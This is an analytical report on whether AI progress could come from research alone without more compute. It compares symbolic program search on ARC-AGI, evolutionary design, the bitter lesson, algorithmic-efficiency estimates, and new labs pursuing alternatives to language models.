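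However, those three scores come from private tasks, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps secret and uses to choose the winners, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains. Anyone can download the public tasks with their answers, and developers who study them may unintentionally fit their system to those tasks. AlexNot might do worse on puzzles that its designers could not have seen.

The result of combining AlexNot with a neural system is therefore more convincing. Case and Danger joined it to NVARC, the winning entry from 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.03%. The two scores may come from different tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a gain of several points would mean that AlexNot solved puzzles that NVARC missed.

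The best deep learning systems now score far higher. AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2%. These models have much more compute than contest entries are allowed, but contest scores have risen almost as high. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning system, which ran offline and used open-source AI, scored 91.25% on the private tasks and that four teams passed 85%. Faisal attributes the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and systems that adapt during the test, so hybrid methods may explain part of it.

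Small deep networks have also done well. A researcher at Cognizant tried to train a network to guide an evolutionary search on the original ARC puzzles, but it worked less well than hoped. A supporting network, a transformer with 75 million weights, was more successful. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), it solved about 76% of the original public puzzles and 17% of ARC-AGI-2, after a little over four hours of training and testing on one H100 chip. AlexNot still uses much less compute, but a system evidently doesn't have to be symbolic to make progress on these puzzles with little compute.

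Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept for adding more symbolic parts to AI, partly because people can read and check all of its reasoning. They do not think AI should return to purely symbolic methods.

### Whether ARC has vindicated Chollet

Early results on ARC supported Chollet's argument. In 2020, a hand-coded program search won the first public contest by solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet says that language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, yet their score on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10% when they had to answer without extra reasoning. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, October 2024) declared that deep learning was not enough.

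Two months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at about $200 a task, and 88% at over $20,000 a task. Chollet accepted that it showed signs of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar kinds of problems. He also took the result as support for his view, because o3 explored many lines of reasoning during the test, whereas earlier models had relied on what they had stored in training.

Chollet was right that making models bigger would not have been enough. But gradient descent trained o3 to reason in this way, and little of it would remain without its network, so it is a deep learning system by this report's test for another method. Chollet's prediction that AI would need search was more accurate than his prediction that the search would need explicit programs.

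### Letting evolution do the designing

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) leaving much more of the design to a search. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one at a time and eventually put them together. He lists dozens of parts that people have already invented and doubts that anyone knows how many are missing. Even a complete set could be very hard to combine, which is a serious worry for a project like Goertzel's, because a part that works well with some others may work badly with the rest.

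An AI-generating algorithm would search for the whole design. It has three components, which Clune calls pillars:

- One searches for the structure of the learner, such as how the layers of a network connect.
- Another searches for the rule by which the learner learns.
- The last invents environments for it to learn in, and makes them harder as the learner improves.

Clune considers the environments the hardest and least-studied part. A program that plays Go against itself will become very good at Go, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry, because nothing in its environment requires either. Researchers also cannot select for intelligence from the start. Clune borrows an example in which someone gives IQ tests to bacteria and breeds the best performers. All the bacteria would score zero, so the tests would not show which ones to breed. He wants algorithms that keep producing new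 challenges without aiming at a fixed goal.

Clune's best argument is that Darwinian evolution, a simple process, has already produced the human mind. He calls learning as much as possible automatically "the only approach that we are certain can work". He thought this approach was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, though he was very unsure.

But evolution had an entire planet and billions of years. An artificial version relies less on human ideas and more on compute, since it has to build and test every candidate. Giving a million learners the equivalent of a human lifetime of experience each would cost $200 billion at $200,000 per lifetime, the rough 2025 price mentioned earlier. Researchers could look for shortcuts, such as discarding weak candidates early, but more researchers without more computers would be poorly placed to pursue this approach. Clune himself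 expects the approach to benefit from the growth in compute that underlies the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that exploit more computing power usually win.

Evolution also seems unlikely to lead away from deep learning. Most of the work Clune describes is a search for better neural networks, often with candidates trained by gradient descent. In 2020, Google researchers went further with AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. The search produced small neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method people had already found. The tasks were simple and suited such networks, so this doesn't prove that a larger search would produce the same method, but it offers little encouragement to anyone hoping for an alternative.

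More recent work depends on deep learning from the start. In 2025, Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that modifies its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from. Its score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%. A language model with fixed weights proposed the changes. If language models stopped improving, a search like this could still make better use of them, but only within the limits of what the models can do.

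### From puzzles to general intelligence

ARC suits program search unusually well because the grids are already divided into cells and colours, the examples give an exact check on every candidate, and the rules are short. Vision is much harder to program. Chollet says that a program coded by hand might need thousands of lines to recognise handwritten digits with 90% accuracy. A neural network does better with much less effort. A purely symbolic system would have to solve the problem of vision before it could do most of the work that people do.

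Case and Danger offer some evidence that their approach works beyond grids. A variant of AlexNot rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data. This extends the approach to new domains, but an equation is also a short program that can be checked exactly. Evidence from less clearly defined tasks, such as following a conversation or finding things in an unfamiliar kitchen, would be more informative.

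Hand-built knowledge can also be narrower than a high score suggests. ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, is made of small games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, running inside software that people had tailored to one of the games, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

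The same caution applies to deep learning. When GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation said that this was no proof of AGI, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. If a nearly perfect score doesn't establish general intelligence, a score of 13% can't either. AlexNot does show that a program without a neural network can learn some new rules from a handful of examples, very cheaply. That is relevant because learning as fast as a person is half of the definition of AGI used here, but learning some rules is a long way from learning a job.

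The advocates reply that hardly anyone has tried. Marcus wrote in 2022 that almost all research investment had moved to deep learning, and Chollet calls program synthesis "very niche". Two people got AlexNot to 13%, a score that few of the 1,455 teams in the previous year's contest had beaten. We don't know what a thousand people would achieve. They might build a library of operations that made long programs easy to find, or they might keep adding special cases that each helped with one kind of puzzle.

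Researchers tend to follow results, though, and symbolic AI had most of the field's attention for decades, including the era of expert systems. The ARC contests are also a fairly good test of the complaint about neglect, because they offer large prizes, limit everyone's compute and allow any method. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning team, 3,543 teams took part in the ARC-AGI-2 contest in 2026. Deep learning was central to the top three entries in 2025. An advocate of symbolic methods can fairly object that teams using deep learning start with free models that cost other people millions of dollars to train, while a team writing a program searcher has nothing comparable to build on. That is a good argument for funding a similar foundation for symbolic methods, but it gives little idea of how well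 systems built on it would work.

A stall in deep learning would probably bring these methods many more researchers. Today's networks would still be available, though, and most of the methods' advocates would want to use them. Marcus and Chollet would rely on them for perception, Goertzel would give them a supporting role, and Case and Danger want language models to become hybrids. AlexNot and AXIOM use no neural networks, but both have so far been shown to work only on small, tidy problems.

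## The case that progress comes from computing power

Hand-built methods often look promising on small problems and then fall behind. Researchers who credit computing power with most of AI's progress think this happens because such methods can't make good use of more compute.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. The available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers improve their systems by adding what they know about the problem. Sutton says this always helps in the short term, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge tends to make a system worse at using more compute. A simpler method that relies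 on search or learning eventually overtakes that system.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

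Sutton names search and learning as the two techniques that seem to keep improving however much compute they get. Program search and simulated evolution are both kinds of search, so the case for computing power doesn't imply that deep learning must beat every other method. Sutton's criticism would apply to the operations and pattern-matchers that Case and Danger wrote for AlexNot, but much less to Clune's plan to let a search invent the learner.

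The lesson also depends on compute continuing to grow. Sutton writes that if compute were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. Read strictly, "research effort alone" means that compute stays constant, so his argument implies that hand-built methods would have a better chance than they have had so far. But it gives no reason to expect them to reach general intelligence, since he thinks the contents of minds are far too complex for people to write down.

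### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out many of the key ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks only became dominant after people started training them on graphics chips, which companies had developed largely for video games. These chips do many multiplications at once, and multiplications make up most of a neural network's computation.

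Sutton and Hooker both explain AI's history by the hardware available, but they would draw different conclusions about a neglected method. Sutton would take a long record of poor results as evidence that the method can't use extra compute. Hooker would give that record little weight unless the method had hardware that suited it. Someone who judged neural networks by their results in 1990, for example, would have badly underestimated them.

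Today's hardware may still favor some methods over others. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that newer networks could owe part of their efficiency to matrix multiplications and other steps that chips can run in parallel. Program search benefits less from such chips because it constantly branches and tests.

Hooker's argument is a good reason not to dismiss old ideas, but it doesn't support the case for research alone. If a method needs a different kind of chip, someone has to design and manufacture that chip. Hardware also doesn't explain every method's disappointing results. AlexNot costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle to run, so a shortage of suitable chips is probably not its main problem.

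### Measuring the value of better algorithms

Researchers usually measure an algorithm's value by the compute it saves. If an old algorithm needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 20, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

AlexNet, an image classifier, set off the deep learning boom in 2012. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match its performance with 44 times less training compute. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a much larger gain for language models, about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

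These numbers depend heavily on the choice of target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the pace might vary by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the target. An old algorithm can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes the new one look less valuable.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also describe a small experiment that comes close to testing ideas without extra scale. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt an early neural network by Yann LeCun and others. He kept it the same size but used modern training techniques, and it made 60% fewer errors. Three decades of ideas had improved the network, though it was still tiny.

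### Where the 22,000 came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern transformer and reversed its improvements one at a time, a procedure called ablation. The improvements included better ways to represent word order, keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range and adjust the size of training steps.

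Most of these had a gain of less than 2. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older type of network, gives 21.7. When the researchers tested the improvements together, they got only 7.9, so the effects overlapped a good deal. Published estimates for three other changes (better training data, better ways of splitting up text, and networks that use only some of their parts for each word) would raise the total to about 76, which is still about 290 times too small.

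Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some improvements save more compute as models get bigger. To find out, they compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the main kind of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The researchers trained both kinds at many sizes and measured how badly they predicted text. After subtracting the error that no model could avoid, they found that the rest fell as a power of training compute C:

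error = A × C^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Suppose a transformer trained with compute C does as well as an LSTM trained with g times as much. Setting the two errors equal shows that g grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage, g, by about 2.4.

Later refinements to the transformer, by contrast, save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size, because a transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

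The other scale-dependent change was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and others recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. By their formula, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly ten in this example. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

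At the scale of 2023 models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 over LSTMs. Gains multiply, so working out each one's share requires logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

| Change | Gain | Log₁₀ of gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
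| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The top two rows make up the 88% mentioned earlier. The figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times 3,360, and the researchers think better data, improvements they didn't count, or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the difference.

That extrapolation is the study's main weakness. The experiments used at most roughly 10¹⁷ operations, and their largest transformer had 29 million weights. A typical large training run in 2023 used about 1.3 × 10²² operations, over 100,000 times as many. Extending the two fitted lines that far multiplies the transformer's advantage by nearly 100, and nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most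 of the gain across that range, so the general finding is more reliable than the 88% figure.

A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the researchers removed only six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. Most of the comment's examples come from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, which came out after the period the study covers. The objection is therefore a weak criticism of the estimate for 2012 to 2023, but a good reason not to assume that later progress followed the same pattern.

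Some research also gets counted as compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that as chips get faster and companies connect more of them, engineers have to work hard to keep them all in use. If they succeed, an outsider sees a company using more compute but not better algorithms, even though the extra chips would have been partly wasted without the engineers' ideas.

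### The recent evidence for algorithms

Jared Kaplan now attributes most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to algorithmic progress, as he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his evidence that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times what GPT-4 took, although the training compute of notable models had been growing about fourfold every year.

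METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the company's recent acceleration in AI development, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, better algorithms account for about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

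The sixfold figure is very uncertain. When Ho and colleagues looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, the yearly savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of around 10-fold. They considered this check quite unreliable because they had little data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates, giving the most weight to savings in running models rather than training them. The result was about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

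Much of the recent progress has come after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the move to models that reason before they answer. Anthropic's data show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, Radar Digital reports.

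Gundlach's study stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it provides no evidence against Kaplan's view of these newer methods. The newer methods also use compute, but outside pretraining. In reinforcement learning, models attempt huge numbers of tasks, and reasoning models do much more computing for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though it made them much more expensive to run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

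### How both sides can be right

Gundlach's figures show why people can agree on the history and disagree about what caused it. Roughly a decade of new algorithms was equivalent to perhaps 20 times more compute at 10¹⁶ operations, and 3,360 times more at 1.3 × 10²² operations. If AI companies had kept using LSTMs and only increased compute from the lower level to the higher one, they would have gained a factor of 1.3 million, compared with perhaps 20 if they had adopted every new algorithm without increasing compute. Doing both gave them the equivalent of about 4.4 billion times more compute for an LSTM.

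Research was worth a factor of 3,360 if the algorithms are valued at the scale where companies use them, but it would have achieved only a factor of 20 without bigger machines. The lower figure is more relevant to the question about research effort alone, and it is smaller than the 32-fold gain the researchers expect from Moore's law over ten years.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress can rise even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. Its algorithm appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

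Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this effect hardly distorts the figures AI companies use. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company should test its 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. There, they match what the 2025 algorithms could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a gain of a factor of 2.5.

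Davidson is probably right that comparing each model with its recent predecessor causes much less distortion than comparing it with an LSTM. But small distortions compound over time. Over ten years, annual gains of 3.3-fold would multiply to about 170,000-fold, and annual gains of 2.5-fold to about 9,500-fold. An estimate good enough to predict the next year or two could be badly wrong about a decade of research on fixed machines.

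Researchers may also need compute to *find* good ideas. Kaplan and his colleagues got the balance of model size and data wrong in 2020 partly because they drew their conclusions from models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do worse than their rivals at small scale but better at large scale. A laboratory with only small machines would test such an algorithm, see a poor result and have no reason to continue.

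OpenAI's experience fits the view that progress comes from both research and computing power. Its models' ability to predict text improved steeply in 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He also says that deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple insights for years. If so, having more researchers could uncover some of those insights sooner, at least where a small experiment can show their value.

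### Whether researchers can replace compute

Using the data described at the start, Whitfill and Wu reached opposite results on whether labour can replace compute, depending on how they measured compute. With raw research compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute. With the number of nearly full-sized experiments as the input, it was about zero, which suggests that labour can't.

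A company's research compute can grow while the number of full-sized experiments it can run falls. If its research compute grows tenfold but its largest model comes to need 100 times more compute, it can run only a tenth as many full-sized experiments as before. Which number matters depends on the idea researchers are testing. Gundlach's results suggest that they can test many refinements on small models, because the benefit is about the same at every size. Small tests would reveal only a fraction of the value of an idea like the transformer.

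Tadepalli uses an intermediate elasticity of 0.61, taken from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In the earlier example, where labour and compute start equal and have equal weight, ten times more researchers would then raise effective research effort about 2.1-fold. Even an unlimited number of researchers would raise it only about threefold. The compute in Tadepalli's model is used to run AI researchers, and he warns that the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

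Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give people much more weight. They model AI research output as

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is computing resources, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. The exponents come from the finances of American research organisations, which spend about 80% of the value they add on staff. With fixed compute, ten times more researchers would produce 6.3 times more output. With a fixed number of researchers, ten times more compute would produce only 1.6 times more.

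Compute could still have driven most of the historical growth, because it grew so fast. Computing resources doubled about every two years, and raising that growth to the power 0.2 gives a doubling of output every ten years. The numbers of AI papers and patents grew at about that rate. Scores on AI benchmarks improved faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk think this may be partly because AI's share of all computing rose, whereas their model holds it constant.

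Their model is more useful for explaining that history than for predicting what a freeze would do. Its formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so the model can't show whether researchers can replace compute. The payroll figures also show what organisations chose to spend on staff when they could buy more computers, which may be very different from what extra staff would achieve if the organisations couldn't buy more.

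### Beyond deep learning

Almost all the measurements come from deep learning, and some probably don't apply to other methods. LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks trained by gradient descent, and their error falls smoothly as compute grows. Program search gains much less from extra compute than from a better choice of operations, as the earlier puzzle example showed. Small experiments also wouldn't mislead researchers if a few chips are enough to train a brain-like system, as Byrnes expects.

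The LSTM comparison also shows how hard it is to judge a neglected method fairly. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how best to scale up LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Working out how to scale transformers took the field years. Researchers long believed that the simplest form of gradient descent trained transformers much less well than Adam, a popular variant, until a 2025 study found settings that almost closed the gap. Any new method will be compared with methods that thousands of people have already tuned. More researchers could do the same tuning for a new one, but for a large model the test runs would themselves take a lot of compute.

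Sutton's evidence depends less on deep learning than the measurements do. Neither the chess program of 1997 nor the statistical speech recognisers of the 1970s used neural networks, yet both beat their rivals by using more computation. This suggests that successful AI methods commonly depend on compute. But each of his examples covers a single task, and nobody knows whether a general learner would have to follow the same pattern.

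## The case that any successor will grow out of deep learning

The inventors of the next method will need chips, software and skilled colleagues, most of which are now devoted to deep learning. Partly for that reason, some people who doubt that language models can reach general intelligence still expect their replacement to be closely related to deep learning. They would welcome a new paradigm, but see little sense in waiting for one that is independent of deep learning.

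### A family tree of methods

Scott Alexander argues this on Astral Codex Ten by tracing the ancestry of today's AI models. Neural networks appeared in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017. Chatbots trained on human feedback followed in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. Any two chatbots share a very recent ancestor, whereas a chatbot and some other descendant of the 1967 networks share only a remote one. Alexander asks critics who say that AGI needs a new paradigm how far back researchers would have to branch off.

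If AI research has taken a wrong turn, Alexander thinks researchers wouldn't have to backtrack far. He argues that the brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely be one too, and that deep learning seems a reasonable way to get the brain's kind of learning onto a computer. The best-known critics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, also think the mistake was recent, since both object to language models in particular. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still be a deep learning system, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Based on the nine years since the transformer appeared, Alexander estimates a 25% chance of another advance as big within three years.

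He says earlier paradigms were useful because they let researchers keep scaling after an old method had stopped turning extra compute into better results. Language models still improve with extra compute, so companies won't risk much on alternatives. If scaling stopped improving them, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already had. Scaling would then resume from where it had stopped.

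The tree is a poor guide to the next paradigm because it includes only the ancestors of the method that won. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that adjusted its connections with experience. By 1971, as Transformer recounts, most of the field preferred hand-coded rules. Someone reasoning as Alexander does would then have expected the next paradigm to descend from those rules, but it came from neural networks, which most researchers had left. Alexander's inference from the brain to deep learning is also weak, since a network can learn by a rule other than gradient descent.

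The confusion could last much longer than a few months. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer, warns that a new paradigm may at first give worse results than the old one. Neural networks existed for decades before they beat the alternatives across many fields. A company that tried each proposal for a few weeks could easily discard the right one.

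Alexander's argument about resources is stronger. A new kind of large network would already have suitable chips, programming tools and experienced engineers. A system that searches for programs could make much less use of them, and brain emulation would still require scans that aren't yet available.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create the image classifier AlexNet, calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks more scale is no longer enough by itself, but he still wants a great deal of compute for testing new ideas.

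In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. He was frank with investors about how little he could promise. According to Mint, he said on a podcast in late 2025 that he had promising ideas and wanted to investigate them. By then he had raised $3 billion.

The chipmaker Nvidia invested another $5 billion in SSI, Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, in July 2026. The figure comes from a person briefed on the deal (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). SSI has no product, but it expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In the joint announcement, Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia had seen some of that research before it invested.

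SSI has not disclosed its method, but it is probably a form of deep learning. Sutskever has worked on neural networks throughout his career, and a company wouldn't order so many of Nvidia's chips unless its method ran well on them and improved with scale. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* puts SSI's staff at around 50 and its total funding at about $8 billion, or roughly $160 million per employee. SSI is therefore relying on a few researchers with very large computers, not on research effort alone.

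### LeCun's world models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work that brought deep learning into the mainstream. He complains that Silicon Valley has become "LLM-pilled", meaning too sure that bigger language models will lead to human-like intelligence. He says this has produced a "monoculture". According to Observer, he told an audience in June 2026 that improving language models could be one path but was "kind of a slow way".

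His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A system that tries to predict every pixel of a video has to guess how each leaf on a windblown tree will move, which is hopeless and usually pointless. JEPA predicts a summary instead. Let x be the part of a video that the system sees and y a part hidden from it. One network, the encoder E, turns each into a short list of numbers, and another, the predictor P, tries to get from the first list to the second. In its simplest form, training reduces

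error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can lower this error by leaving out the leaves and keeping the road. It could also reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same summary, but then it would learn nothing, so designers have to add something that keeps the summaries different. The system chooses an action by predicting the summary that each possible action would lead to and picking the action whose predicted summary is closest to its goal.

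A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command, though it had not seen them before. This kind of planning still works only on fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun hopes to extend it to long plans with steps that contain smaller steps, such as a manager's plan for entering a new market.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI aims to use world models in industrial control, robotics and health care. Related work has come from New York University, where LeCun is a professor. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, developed by LeCun and three colleagues, that corrects itself while planning, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. This addresses a weakness of systems whose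 weights stay fixed after training.

LeCun's approach is still deep learning, since gradient descent trains both the encoder and the predictor. If AMI used it to build the first AGI, LeCun would have been right about language models, but this would not show that AGI can be built without deep learning.

### Learning from experience

Other new companies want AI to learn mainly by acting. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025 and raised $1.1 billion. He compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants systems that learn from their own experience, as AlphaZero did. According to FutureSearch, the company had no models, papers or products in August 2026.

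Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far too complicated for any agent to learn once and for all, so agents must keep learning. Networks that do this tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training procedure that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units to keep it able to learn. The procedure still relies mainly on gradient descent to train the network.

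Jerry Tworek, who felt he could no longer do fundamental research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is developing learning algorithms to go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with designs that should scale better than transformers. Tworek wants models that need a hundredth of today's data and never stop learning. Sacra's *Core Automation* lists a first investment of $100 million, and Axios (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was seeking up to $500 million more.

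Someone could replace the transformer, pretraining and today's reinforcement learning and still train a deep network by gradient descent. Tworek has said that deep learning research "is done", which sounds as if he is abandoning deep learning, but Core Automation's stated aims don't make clear whether it will still train deep networks this way.

### Replacing gradient descent

Flapping Airplanes is a better test of Alexander's argument, because it has said it might give up gradient descent. Ben Spector founded it while a doctoral student at Stanford, with his brother Asher and with Aidan Smith. In January 2026 it raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation. It had 11 employees at the time, including an 18-year-old still in high school.

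The company's main complaint about current AI is that it needs too much data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much data as people do. A rough count supports this. Dwarkesh Podcast calculates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words or word-pieces by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A range of 20 trillion to 200 trillion would be 100,000 to a million times the human figure.

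The count somewhat overstates people's advantage because it leaves out everything they see and touch, and whatever evolution supplied before they were born. Ordinary deep learning can also close a little of the gap. By reusing the same text, regularizing the weights and combining several separately trained models, researchers have matched a standard training recipe with about a fifth of the data, at a scale of 200 million tokens. This fivefold saving is useful but far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap.

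Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. A new loss function alone would leave gradient descent in place. Replacing gradient descent would be a much larger step, and Sakana's work shows how easy it is to overstate such a step.

Developers normally work out how to change each weight by backpropagation, which carries the error backwards through the network from the last layer to the first. Sakana calls this biologically impossible and is working on an old alternative from neuroscience called predictive coding. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and each connection changes to reduce the mismatch beside it. In a standard form, the network lowers the sum of those mismatches:

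E = Σ ½‖xₗ − f(Wₗxₗ₋₁)‖²

Here xₗ is the activity of layer l, Wₗ holds the weights leading into it, and f is the response of its units. Each set of weights appears in only one term, so a connection can adjust itself using only nearby information. Earlier versions had trouble with very deep networks, but Sakana's variant can train networks of up to 1,000 layers. If it works at scale, developers could spread training over many separate processors.

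Predictive coding in this form replaces backpropagation but keeps gradient descent, because the weights still move in small steps that lower an error. Sakana's variant is therefore probably an unusual kind of deep learning. Sakana announced the group behind it, the Frontier Intelligence Group, in September 2026. The group's other projects include a network whose units carry information partly in the timing of their activity, and a way to make ordinary transformers run faster. The group is part of Sakana and doesn't depend on a founding investment of its own.

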